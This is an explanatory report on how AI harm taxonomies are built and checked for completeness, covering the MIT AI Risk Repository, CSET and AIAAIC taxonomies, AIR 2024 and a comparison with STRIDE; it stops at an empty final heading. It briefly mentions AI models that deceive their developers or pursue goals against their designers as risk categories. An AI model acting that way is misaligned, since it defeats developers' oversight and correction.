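# Completeness and Validation of AI Harm Taxonomies Used in Risk Assessment

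## What an AI harm taxonomy is and what completeness means

An AI harm taxonomy is a set of defined categories, often arranged in levels, for sorting the harms that AI systems cause. Companies, regulators and researchers use these taxonomies to decide what to look for before a system goes into use and to classify what goes wrong afterwards. Their size varies considerably. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, divides harm into two groups and suggests a few categories in each. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) counts 9 top-level categories and 69 below them in a taxonomy that grew out of AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. Some related taxonomies sort something other than harms. The MIT AI Risk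 Repository, for example, has one taxonomy that sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and another that sorts them by cause.

An assessor who works from a taxonomy may never look for harms it omits, so its completeness matters. But "complete" has at least four meanings in this field, and one of them takes almost no effort to meet.

### Harm, hazard, risk and incident

A harm is a setback that has occurred to the interests of a person, a group, an institution or the environment. A hazard is a source of possible harm. Risk is the possibility of a harm, usually expressed by its likelihood and severity. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) illustrate the difference between hazard and risk with the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the Queen Elizabeth. An incident is a recorded event in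 which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm.

Hoffmann and Frase connect these terms with the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. That failure is the hazard, and the risk is how likely the car is to hit someone because of it and how bad the injuries would be. If the car runs the light and injures a pedestrian, the injury is a harm and the record of the crash is an incident. If the pedestrian jumps clear, the record is still an incident, but a near miss. If the junction is empty, there is no harm or near miss, but the hazard remains. Someone can use the taxonomy after the crash to file the injury under "physical health or safety". An engineer can also use it earlier, taking that category as a prompt to ask how the car might hurt people.

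Publications define "harm", "hazard" and "incident" differently. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for committees that write safety standards, limits harm to injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. Hoffmann and Frase let "AI harm" include harm that has not happened but reasonably could. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses "AI incident" only for events that led to actual harm and "AI hazard" for potentially harmful events. ISO/IEC instead uses "hazard" for the source of the danger. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and reports that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

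Laws also differ in what they count as an incident, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) show in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. A "serious incident" under the EU AI Act requires realised harm, while California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer and nobody has yet been harmed. Anyone who tests a taxonomy against a collection of incidents therefore relies on a particular definition of an incident.

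### What a missing category does to an assessment

Risk assessments follow a fairly standard order. In the ISO/IEC procedure, the assessor identifies the likely users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, then identifies each hazard, estimates and evaluates the risk from it, and reduces any risk that is not tolerable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI follows the same order. According to CSET, providers identify a model's systemic risks, analyse their likelihood and severity, and repeat the process until the level of risk is acceptable across all identified risks.

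If nobody identifies a harm, nobody estimates its likelihood, designs a test for it or reports on it. The ISO/IEC guide states that "safe" means protected from recognised hazards, and that the public is mistaken to take it to mean protected from all hazards.

Kaplan and Garrick's notation shows what the omission does to the arithmetic. They treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each scenario *s* gets a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

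R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

If the scenarios do not overlap, the analyst finds the probability of damage at or above some level by adding the probabilities of all the scenarios that reach it. Omitting one of these scenarios lowers the total by that scenario's probability, just as scoring it at zero would. However, a reviewer can see a zero in the table and dispute the analyst's judgement, but has no entry to dispute when the scenario is missing.

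Gaps in a taxonomy affect counts of harm as well as forecasts. The current version of CSET's framework for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, records three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content such as misinformation, differential treatment, and harm to rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase acknowledge that privacy violations and psychological harm are also relevant, but leave them for possible later editions. A tally by category therefore has no figure for psychological harm, which is not evidence that AI systems rarely cause it.

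The best-known evidence on whether experienced assessors would notice a missing category comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), a study of cars that will not start. A fault tree is a diagram that organises the things that could go wrong into branches. One group of students saw a full tree, with six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups each saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

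One shortened fault tree for a car that won't start left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief. According to *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), students should have raised the probability of "other" from 7.8% to 46.8% to account for the missing branches. They only doubled it, and spread the rest over the branches they could see. In a second study, people shown a shortened tree also judged starting failures as a whole to be less likely.

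Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, were almost as insensitive to the cuts as the students. But a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, although they too failed to adjust fully. The size of the effect may not carry over to AI harms, because cars are a familiar technology and these were trees of causes. The direction probably does carry over, since few assessors have as much experience with harms from a newly released model as mechanics have with ignition faults.

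### Four meanings of "complete"

A taxonomy may be complete in any of four senses. It may have a category for every case, which is usually called exhaustiveness. Its categories may be specific enough to act on. Its stated scope may cover the people and systems that matter. Or it may stay adequate as the technology changes.

A list of scenarios can easily be made logically complete by adding a category called "other", which by definition contains everything not listed elsewhere. Kaplan and Garrick proposed this in response to critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents. The critics complained that the real list of scenarios is infinite while any analysis is finite, and they worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed about the list but not that reactors should therefore go unbuilt, since the list of scenarios for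 every alternative to a reactor is also unfinished.

They admitted that this looks like a trick, but argued that it is a little more than that. Once "other" is on the list, the analyst has to give it a probability, and can use the fact that no such scenario has occurred yet, since any that had would have its own row. If unlisted accidents happen at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of T years without one is e^(−λT), so a long record without such accidents is evidence against a high rate.

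That reasoning suits AI less well than it suits nuclear plants, which resemble one another and run for decades. AI systems change too fast to build up a long record under similar conditions, and a clean record means little if harms go unnoticed. The Dutch tax authority's fraud-prediction system wrongly accused thousands of families, disproportionately immigrants, and it took investigative journalists to expose this in 2018. The "other" category in a harm taxonomy also typically has no probability attached. Hoffmann and Frase include one because they expect that no version of their framework will describe every harm in a data source. That is sensible record-keeping, but it does not make the named categories more complete.

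Dividing everything into A and not-A also makes a taxonomy exhaustive. The CSET framework, for example, classifies every harm as either tangible, meaning material and observable, or intangible. This division is useful because annotators agree more readily about tangible harms such as broken arms than about intangible ones such as distress, but it doesn't show an assessor whether anyone has considered privacy. The shortened car diagrams were also exhaustive because they had a box for all other problems, yet the people who used them still overlooked the ignition.

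An assessor needs categories that suggest what to do. "Harm to physical health or safety" covers both a scraped knee and the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people. A safety team can do more with "the system gives wrong dosage advice". But narrow categories leave gaps, and they create more boundaries for people classifying cases to disagree about. Widening the categories closes the gaps but groups together cases that need quite different remedies. Hoffmann and Frase say their design balances adding detail against grouping similar cases. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether incident taxonomies can be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative. Until someone solves it, readers can learn little from a claim that a taxonomy covers every case unless they also know what share of cases ended up in "other" and roughly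 how broad the remaining categories are.

A list can be faultless within its scope and still leave out people who get hurt. Golpayegani and colleagues compare two relevant definitions of risk. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The ISO vocabulary of risk management defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice tends to mean an organisation's objectives. A bank could list every threat to its own objectives without mentioning an applicant whom its model wrongly rejects, unless the rejection leads to a lawsuit against the bank.

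Rules about causation also narrow the scope. CSET counts the fatal collision between a self-driving Uber and a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 as an AI harm. It does not count the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi, because staff had failed to deploy the brakes after a maintenance check. This distinction is reasonable for a study of AI behaviour, but a railway's safety officer would want both kinds of crash included.

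*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) derives a taxonomy from Reddit commentary and compares it by hand with the MIT list. The Reddit taxonomy has no category for environmental harm or the welfare of AI systems, both of which are on the MIT list. Whether these omissions are defects depends on what the taxonomy is used for. If people on Reddit seldom discuss the water consumption of data centres, a taxonomy of what they discuss is right to leave it out, but a planning authority that used the same taxonomy would have a serious gap in its assessment. Whether AI welfare belongs in a taxonomy depends on whether AI systems have interests at all, which no test of coverage can establish.

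A taxonomy can also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". It would still be exhaustive, but nearly useless. Revising the taxonomy fixes this but makes counts from before and after the revision hard to compare.

Golpayegani and colleagues built a machine-readable vocabulary of AI risk through seven successive versions of the AI Act. The top-level concepts barely changed, but new sub-classes kept appearing, so they separated a small stable core from a larger vocabulary that can grow. They judged that an exhaustive, commonly agreed taxonomy was not practical for them to provide. This split is probably the best available answer, though it leaves the detailed layer that assessors work with permanently unfinished.

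### Why a test can refute completeness but never prove it

A taxonomy is complete in the strict sense if every harm within its stated scope fits one of its named categories. An "other" category doesn't count, because any harm would fit it. One harm within scope that fits no named category is enough to refute a claim of completeness, but no number of harms that fit can prove it, because the next one may not.

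People must agree that an incident was a harm before they can use it to show that a taxonomy is incomplete. In October 2020, an AI-powered camera at a Scottish football club kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, and viewers missed much of the match. Hoffmann and Frase report that some would call this an inconvenience, while others would see emotional distress to the fans or the referee. Whether the incident exposes a gap in a taxonomy with no category for distress depends on which view is right.

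*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) shows that a finding of completeness can depend on how strictly themes are matched to categories. It uses ten fixed categories to classify the AI risks that companies mention in their annual reports. To check the categories, the researchers had a model label about 100 of these mentions freely, without seeing the categories, and then merged the labels into eight themes. Six themes matched a fixed category. The researchers placed the other two, data governance and model ethics, in the nearest category and concluded that nothing major in the sample was missing. A stricter judge might have counted data governance as a gap.

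Four of the ten categories, including environmental impact and national security, never appeared in the sample, so it could not validate them. If 3% of all such mentions fit no category, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about one time in twenty. A larger sample of annual reports would still contain only what companies choose to tell their shareholders.

Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2019), in *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, also recognize that the possible futures are infinite, so they use a weaker standard than proof of completeness. They call a set of scenarios comprehensive when the remaining uncertainty is small enough to decide conclusively whether the system is safe. This goal is more useful than proof, but someone has to estimate the remaining uncertainty, and a list of categories does not provide that estimate.

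A single search method is not enough either. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, observe that different methods can produce different sets of scenarios for the same problem. Researchers have therefore tested AI harm taxonomies in several ways, using formal criteria, comparison with other lists, incident records and user reports, agreement between classifiers, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), tabletop exercises and hazard analysis.

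## How harm taxonomies are built

Most builders of AI harm taxonomies draw their categories from one of four kinds of material: published research and expert opinion, earlier taxonomies, records of incidents, or the policies of companies and governments. The taxonomy drawn from Reddit commentary is one of the few exceptions. Builders often give little detail about how they derived their categories from the material. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a preprint revised in 2025, covers 65 documents that classify AI risks, and 25 of these do not describe a method in detail.

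### Expert judgement and published research

Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known early list in 2021 as *Ethical and social risks of harm from language models* and revised it in 2022 as *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*. They drew on their own expertise and existing research to sort the risks of language models into six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from human-computer interaction, such as trusting a chatbot too much; and environmental and socioeconomic harms.

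They also marked each risk as observed or anticipated. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) gives a total of 21 risks, while the table that Slattery and colleagues adapted from the 2022 paper has 20, half of them anticipated. Fraud, help with writing code for cyberattacks and damage to creative workers' livelihoods were still marked as anticipated in 2022, so a list compiled only from incidents at the time would probably have omitted them.

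*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023), by Shelby and colleagues, was led from Google Research and covered a wider range of technology. Sociotechnical harms arise from a system and its social setting together. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues report in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) that Shelby's team surveyed 172 papers.

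This method never establishes that a list of harms is complete. A literature survey ends when its authors have read the papers that meet their criteria, and a group of experts stops when nobody raises anything new or time runs out. A survey can also find only harms that someone has already written about, and Weidinger and colleagues deliberately covered only language models. Later taxonomies have drawn on both lists, and a much larger project started from Weidinger's six areas.

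### Existing taxonomies: the MIT AI Risk Repository

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the preprint, describes a database of 1,725 risks that researchers at MIT, the University of Queensland and several other institutions collected from 74 existing frameworks. Each entry is a category or subcategory from one of those frameworks, so there are far fewer than 1,725 different risks. Loss of privacy, for instance, appears many times, because 59% of the documents in the 2025 version cover it.

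The team searched Scopus (a large index of academic publications) and seven preprint servers on 4 April 2024. They looked for English-language records that combined a term for AI with a word such as "taxonomy" or "framework" and a word such as "risk" or "harm". Together with citation searches and experts' suggestions, this produced 17,288 records, 9,343 of which nobody looked at.

The team skipped so many records because they used ASReview, a program that learns from reviewers' decisions and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the top of the list. Two reviewers worked down the list, planning to stop once they met a set of rules, including that the last 50 records were all irrelevant and that four papers they already knew to be relevant had appeared. Only three of the four appeared, and the last was several thousand places further down, which the team blamed on a bug. They switched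 to a different ranking model, found the missing paper within the first two records, and stopped after another 50 irrelevant ones.

Rules of this kind aim to catch 95% of the relevant records. The second model and a further round of checks make it less likely that many were missed. But the reviewers noticed the first model's failure only because they knew which paper to expect. An obscure framework could have been ranked just as low without breaking any rule.

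They read 91 documents in full and accepted 43. Fewer than half of these (21) came from the database search, while 13 came from following citations and nine from experts. All 31 documents they added by December 2025 came from recommendations by authors already in the database, other experts or people using a public form. Recommendations are a good way to find frameworks that people in the field know about, but they probably miss much of the work from outside those people's networks.

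Between May 2024 and March 2025, the team accepted 22 of 44 recommended documents. From then until December 2025, they accepted 9 of 78. Few frameworks may remain to be found, or people may have started recommending documents that the rules exclude.

The team excluded documents in languages other than English because they lacked the resources to find and translate them. They also excluded documents about a single place, economic sector, AI tool or category of risk, adding the risk-category restriction after registering their plan for the review. Book chapters, theses and commentaries were ineligible too. Even a good, detailed taxonomy of privacy harms, or of the errors that diagnostic software makes, therefore could not contribute a category. Slattery and colleagues suggest that people who work in a narrow field may do better with a specialist taxonomy.

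The MIT AI Risk Repository has no planned end date. According to its *Repository Update* (2025), it started with 43 frameworks in August 2024 and added 13 that December, nine in April 2025 and nine in December 2025. The number of entries rose from 777 to 1,725.

### How best-fit synthesis works

To sort the entries, the team used best-fit framework synthesis, a method that earlier researchers had used for reviews in health research. The analyst picks the existing framework that best suits the purpose and tries to place every item in it. The analyst then looks for themes among the items that do not fit, adds or changes categories to accommodate them, and repeats the process until the framework can take all the relevant items. This is quicker than creating categories from scratch, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting framework shapes how the analyst sees everything else.

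They started from Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy because researchers cited it widely, its categories were among the most comprehensive, and its authors had already revised it over several publications. (For a separate taxonomy of causes, they started from a 2016 paper by Yampolskiy.) The result is the repository's taxonomy of seven domains, called the Domain Taxonomy. The preprint's appendix sets out each round:

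| Stage | Entries coded | Top level | Lower level | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy | None yet | 6 | 20 | Starting point |
| After round 1 | 100 | 7 | 24 | New category for the capability and safety of AI systems; new subcategories for security attacks, competitive pressure and governance failure |
| After round 2 | 100 more | 7 | 22 | Labels widened beyond language models; some subcategories merged |
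| After round 3 | The remaining 577 | 7 | 23 | Dangerous capabilities separated from conflicting goals |
| Version of April 2025 onwards | 1,506 by December 2025 | 7 | 24 | New subdomain for risks from several AI systems interacting |

This example of the loop uses an invented entry but real revisions. Suppose the database contains the risk "an AI system becomes able to design weapons". The coder compares it with the descriptions of Weidinger's categories. It has nothing to do with discrimination, privacy, misinformation, users' overtrust, jobs or the environment. Malicious use comes closest, but that requires a person with bad intentions, and the entry doesn't mention one. Coders must take each entry as worded, without guessing what its author meant, so this entry fits none of the categories.

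The coder puts the weapons entry with the other leftovers, which fit none of the original six areas, and looks for themes. Among the first 100 real entries, the most common leftovers were about the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, or about attacks on them. The team added a seventh category, "AI system capability & safety", with a subcategory for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. On the next pass, the coder can put the weapons entry in that subcategory. It fits poorly there because it has no information about the system's goals, but it fits better than in any of the original six areas.

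By the third round, the team saw that this subcategory covered both systems that behave in ways their developers or users did not intend and systems with abilities that could do great damage, so they split it. The weapons entry moved to the new subcategory, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", while an entry about a system that defies its designers stayed in the original one.

The revisions became smaller as the work went on. The first 200 entries produced nearly all of the structure, the next 577 led to one split, and the 948 added after the first release led to one new subdomain. This suggests that the categories are now broad enough to cover most of the risks included in AI risk frameworks. The evidence is weakened by the fact that one author did the coding in all three original rounds, so the stability may partly reflect that person's habits.

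The team could place 87% of the 1,725 entries in a domain. The other 13% lacked the necessary detail or did not meet the team's definition of a risk, so this figure is weak evidence about whether categories are missing. It is also not an independent test, since the team had revised the categories until the entries fitted.

The taxonomy still clearly reflects its starting framework. Its first six domains are Weidinger's six areas under altered names. The seventh, which the starting framework did not have, covers the safety and limitations of AI systems themselves. In the 2025 version it held 26% of the entries, more than any other domain. A team that had started from a taxonomy of catastrophic risks might have split the seventh domain into several and combined discrimination and misinformation into one.

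The newest subdomain also shows how much a taxonomy can depend on a rule about which documents to include. A paper by Hammond and colleagues is one of the few documents in the 2025 version that deal with interacting AI systems, and the team coded it to that subdomain alone. The paper looks much like the single-risk documents that the rules exclude. Users of a taxonomy may also lag behind its revisions. The AI Incident Database, for example, has described the MIT taxonomy as having 23 subdomains, but it now has 24.

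### Incident records and annotation

Other taxonomies start from past incidents. CSET's annotators spent a year labelling about 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database and used what they learned to define AI harm. Hoffmann and Frase count a case as AI harm only if it has four elements: someone or something that suffers the harm, an event or a plausible threat of one, an AI system, and a direct link between that system's behaviour and the harm.

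The split between tangible and intangible harm came out of the same work, and the suggested intangible categories are those the annotators encountered. Hoffmann and Frase expect each organisation to adapt the categories. The organisation studies its data, defines its terms, adjusts the categories to fit, tests them on a representative set of incidents, then refines them and repeats the process, with no fixed stopping point. Hoffmann and Frase also do not define AI, because a study of all algorithms would need a different definition from a study of image generators.

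CSET's own adaptation for the AI Incident Database shows how practical considerations determine which harms a taxonomy includes. Hoffmann and Frase chose its three intangible categories because they appeared relatively often in the database, interested policymakers and AI researchers, and could be judged by annotators with reasonable certainty. The last reason favours harms that leave evidence in a news report. Psychological harm usually leaves less, which may help to explain why it was postponed.

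In March 2023, more than 99% of the database's reports were in English. Hoffmann and Frase think the database probably also overrepresents newsworthy harms and underrepresents incidents that occur before a system's release, because developers rarely publish information about how they build their systems.

Abercrombie and colleagues worked from AIAAIC's records, which then covered more than 1,500 incidents and issues. Their working group began in June 2023 with an open call and grew to over 25 volunteers, including journalists, lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists. The group met at least every two weeks and settled questions by rough consensus.

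One team building a harm taxonomy first surveyed about 50 users of the AIAAIC repository on what they needed. The team then reviewed existing taxonomies and human rights charters, wrote a first version and showed it to outside experts. After that, team members labelled the same incidents separately, compared their answers, and revised the definitions each week where their labels differed. They made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents in nine rounds between February and April 2024. The published version groups 69 specific harms into nine types.

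The taxonomy covers only near-term harms, not their causes, so that it does not depend on any particular technology. One incident can cause several harms, and similar harms can appear under different types. For example, a decline in one person's health is classed as physical harm, while damage to public health is classed as societal and cultural harm.

Abercrombie and colleagues call the taxonomy a work in progress and set no end date. They measure progress with a score for agreement among annotators, which they expect to rise as the definitions improve. This score is a sensible way to find confusing categories but a much weaker way to find missing ones, because it goes up even if every annotator files an unfamiliar harm under the same slightly wrong heading. The 39 incidents were also less than 3% of those on record. Some of the 69 specific harms probably had little or no testing, and a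 harm that occurs once in several hundred incidents would most likely not have come up.

### Company policies and laws

Another group of taxonomies is built from existing rules. For *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, Zeng and colleagues (2024) collected eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers, mostly documents that tell customers what they may not do with a model. They reviewed every line by hand and avoided language models because the models might make something up.

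Zeng and colleagues merged descriptions when two documents described the same risk in different words. For example, OpenAI barred tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional, and Google barred the unlicensed practice of such professions. They put both under "advice in heavily regulated industries". Only Google's terms for its Gemma models mentioned accounting and government services, so they added these as new categories. They ended up with 314 detailed categories, which they grouped into 45 broader ones, then 16, then four.

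This method has the clearest stopping point, because the work is finished when every risk in the chosen documents has a place in the taxonomy. But the result is complete only with respect to those documents. The total of 314 categories also makes the taxonomy sound more varied than it is. Zeng and colleagues produced 72 privacy categories by pairing each kind of violation with each kind of sensitive data, and 60 discrimination categories by pairing discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics. Together, these make up 42% of the total.

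A taxonomy's categories depend on what the rule-makers care about. None of the company policies mentioned harm to workers, such as undue surveillance or worse jobs, and that category exists only because of an American executive order of October 2023. A taxonomy that draws on government rules will also include some categories that protect the government. Chinese policies contributed "subverting state power" and "damaging state interests", and Zeng and colleagues comment that some of the Chinese regulators' demands amount to censorship.

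Usage policies also change. In 2024, OpenAI removed the categories for depicting violence and for military uses from its policies. Anyone who built a taxonomy from the new text alone would have had less reason to include those harms, even though they had not become less likely.

Zeng and colleagues left out voluntary standards, as well as policies too general to contribute categories, including those of Microsoft and Amazon. They also left out the frameworks that some developers use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, for instance because it could help someone make a biological weapon. These exclusions were reasonable because their aim was to compare legal prohibitions with each other. But *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) soon made the taxonomy the basis of a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for models, so a risk absent from the policies could also be absent from the tests.

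A more recent example is *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which derives a list of risk sources from the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and proposes it as a benchmark for the coverage of other taxonomies. The list should help a company check that it has considered everything the Act requires, but a taxonomy could include every item on it and still omit a harm that the Act does not address.

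Some official documents contain few risk categories to extract. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), written for people who audit AI systems, points out that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires an impact assessment but lists no categories of risk. Auditors have to get the categories elsewhere. The American standards agency NIST does list 12 risk categories for generative AI, from environmental impacts to false statements.

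### How the source material determines the gaps

The preprint by Slattery and colleagues records which of the seven MIT domains each framework touches, and each framework's gaps fairly closely reflect the material it was built from. The 2021 and 2022 taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues, the one by Shelby and colleagues and the one by Abercrombie and colleagues each touch six domains, and all four miss the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. The taxonomy by Zeng and colleagues misses both that domain and misinformation. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, has almost the opposite pattern. It covers system safety, malicious use and socioeconomic harm, but not discrimination, privacy, misinformation or people's interactions with AI.

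The two gaps in Zeng's taxonomy arise because the company policies mostly tell customers what they must not do. The MIT misinformation domain is about falsehoods that a system produces inadvertently, and a company can't forbid its customers to be misled by them. Any taxonomy built mainly from such company policies will tend to be strong on misuse and weak on harms that happen when everyone is following the rules.

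The gap in Abercrombie's taxonomy is harder to judge because much of the missing domain consists of causes of harm. If a self-driving car fails in snow and hits someone, the MIT taxonomy can record a lack of robustness, while Abercrombie's records a physical injury. Leaving out robustness is a choice about scope that leaves no injuries uncounted. But the domain also covers AI that pursues its own goals, and a taxonomy of documented, near-term harms covers few of the possible future harms from such systems.

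Incident records also over-represent harms that somebody notices. A pedestrian's injury makes the news, but a job applicant rejected by an algorithm may never learn that one was used. Abercrombie and colleagues add that developers have little incentive to report problems, because reports expose them to lawsuits and bad publicity. Research papers can cover harms that no journalist has reported, but they reflect where researchers work. Of the 65 documents in the 2025 version of the MIT repository, 29 had a corresponding author in the United States or the United Kingdom.

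Builders increasingly combine several kinds of material, which should fill some of these gaps. The latest additions to the MIT repository include one taxonomy drawn from 499 incidents with generative AI and another from 135 incidents with chatbots. But the lists are not independent. Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed earlier taxonomies, including CSET's and Weidinger's, before they annotated anything. The MIT team then included the taxonomies by Abercrombie, Zeng, Shelby and Weidinger, having also used Weidinger's as their starting point. When a category appears in all of these lists, some of them may have inherited it from others. Combining the lists also can't reveal a harm that all of them omit, and Slattery and colleagues accept that they may have overlooked risks for this reason.

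## How harm taxonomies differ from STRIDE and other security threat models

Microsoft introduced STRIDE, the best-known security threat model, in 1999, long before anyone compiled a taxonomy of AI harms. A threat model is a structured account of how an attacker could violate a system's security properties. A team that works through STRIDE carefully can fairly claim to have considered every type of security threat, but not every type of harm. For example, the analysis could leave no open problems in a medical chatbot that still gives patients dangerous advice.

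### Six threats and six properties

Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) introduced STRIDE in *The threats to our products*, an article in an internal Microsoft journal. It described six types of threat that the company's product teams should look for while designing software. According to *20 Years of STRIDE*, the article did not become public for more than a decade. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article for software developers by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, matched each threat with the security property it violates and the parts of a system where an analyst should look for it.

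| Threat | What happens | Property violated | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes as another user or system | Authentication | Processes, interactors |
| Tampering | Data changes in a way it should not | Integrity | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny an action because nothing proves it | Non-repudiation | Processes, interactors |
| Information disclosure | Data reaches people who should not see it | Confidentiality | Processes, data stores, data flows |
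| Denial of service | The system becomes unavailable or unusable | Availability | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Elevation of privilege | A user gains powers that nobody granted | Authorization | Processes |

Kohnfelder and Garg's original 1999 definition of a STRIDE threat covers any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that has an undesirable effect on system resources such as files. Their examples include a user who accidentally deletes sensitive files and faulty code that corrupts data. A STRIDE threat therefore does not strictly need an attacker, although people often describe STRIDE as a list of attacks. It does require something to go wrong with the system, whereas many AI harms occur without any such failure.

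### Applying STRIDE to a data-flow diagram

The analyst starts by drawing the system as a data-flow diagram. The diagram shows processes (running programs), data stores (files and databases), data flows (the connections that carry data between them), and interactors (the people and outside systems at the edges). Dotted lines mark trust boundaries between parts of the system that should not automatically trust each other. The analyst then considers the threats that apply to each element, plans a defence against each threat, and repeats the process until the remaining threats seem acceptable.

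Hernan and colleagues demonstrate STRIDE on an invented system that collects sales figures from a company's salespeople and produces weekly reports. Their first diagram has a database that data enters but nobody reads, a sign that the designer has left somebody out. They then examine the flow of figures from the salespeople to the server. Someone could read or alter the figures on the way, or block the server on the last day of the quarter. The program that collects the figures is open to all six STRIDE threats. Repudiation, for example, would be a salesperson overwriting earlier figures and then denying it.

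The number of checks depends only on the diagram. With *F* data flows, *S* data stores, *P* processes and *X* interactors, it is:

N = 3F + 3S + 6P + 2X

In the 2008 paper *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack, who was then in charge of the method, adds repudiation to the threats checked for any data store that is a log, because an attacker may delete the log to hide something. Shostack says a typical diagram has 10 to 150 elements, so a large one produces at least 300 checks. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* finds at least 18 threats in a tiny diagram and says many or most of them are not meaningful. For example, if a program will serve any caller, it hardly matters that one caller can impersonate another.

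Microsoft accepted this tedium because the alternative was brainstorming, which, according to Shostack, had problems with completeness and repeatability even when experts did it. A grid of threats and elements makes people consider combinations they would not have thought of.

### In what sense STRIDE is complete

STRIDE is complete relative to its six properties. If security means that a system has all six, then every breach violates at least one of them and falls under the matching threat. This is more useful than completeness achieved by adding an "other" category, because each of the six categories gives the analyst something specific to check. The list is also finite, so a reviewer can see whether anyone skipped a check.

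Even within security, this guarantee covers only types of threat, so an analyst can consider the right type and still miss the actual attack. Hernan and colleagues had already considered tampering with the flow of sales figures, but it took a published list of more specific questions for them to notice that a salesperson could send the same valid figures twice and get credit for both. They also warn that parts that are secure separately may not be secure when joined, and that a finished analysis does not guarantee a secure system.

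The rules about which threats apply to which elements are less general than the six properties. They came from an unpublished analysis of known software flaws, and Shostack makes "no claim of universal applicability" for them. They focus on the kinds of problems that Microsoft issues updates to fix. Shostack suggests that another organisation might add information disclosure by outside parties, which would cover some privacy problems.

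Kohnfelder and Garg listed several concerns "beyond the basic threats". One was software from a trusted company that sends a user's profile back to the company without asking. This is an early example of the kind of problem that harm taxonomies now cover, because the product itself works against its user and nobody has broken into anything.

A harm taxonomy can't get the same guarantee of completeness by copying STRIDE's method. STRIDE's six properties work because designers can specify what makes a system secure. A hospital can decide who may read a patient's record and treat all other access as a breach, but it can't list every way a patient's life might get worse. There is also no agreed list of human interests from which to derive one harm per interest. STRIDE's data flow diagram is also a poor fit because it shows the system and whoever exchanges data with it, so it may leave out others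 who could be harmed, such as a patient's child.

### Four differences between threat models and harm taxonomies

Harm taxonomies differ from STRIDE mainly in that they cover harm to people, groups, institutions and the environment, while STRIDE covers threats to data, programs and access to them. The two overlap when damage to a system hurts somebody, as a leak of medical records does. But a system can fail without hurting anyone, and it can hurt people while working as its designers intended.

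Harm taxonomies and security threat models also differ in the causes they cover. Security analysts concentrate on attackers because an attacker makes rare failures common. Hernan and colleagues give the example of a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing trouble at random. An engineer might dismiss it, but an attacker can create the conditions that trigger it. A harm taxonomy may include deliberate misuse, but it also has to cover honest mistakes and ordinary use, and several taxonomies have separate categories for these.

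A STRIDE analysis lists threats to individual elements of a system, such as tampering with the records database. The categories in a harm taxonomy usually describe setbacks to somebody, whatever part of the system they came from. An engineer can therefore go fairly directly from a STRIDE threat to a repair, which is harder with a broad category of harm. But a list of threats doesn't show who would suffer or how badly.

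A team can also tell when a STRIDE analysis is finished. According to Shostack, Microsoft's reviewers check that the diagram matches the final code, that the team has listed every applicable threat for every element, and that each threat has a defence. Individual staff then sign off the model as complete with regard to trust boundaries. Someone using a harm taxonomy can also check off every category, but this shows only that they considered the categories someone thought to include.

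### A medical-advice chatbot examined both ways

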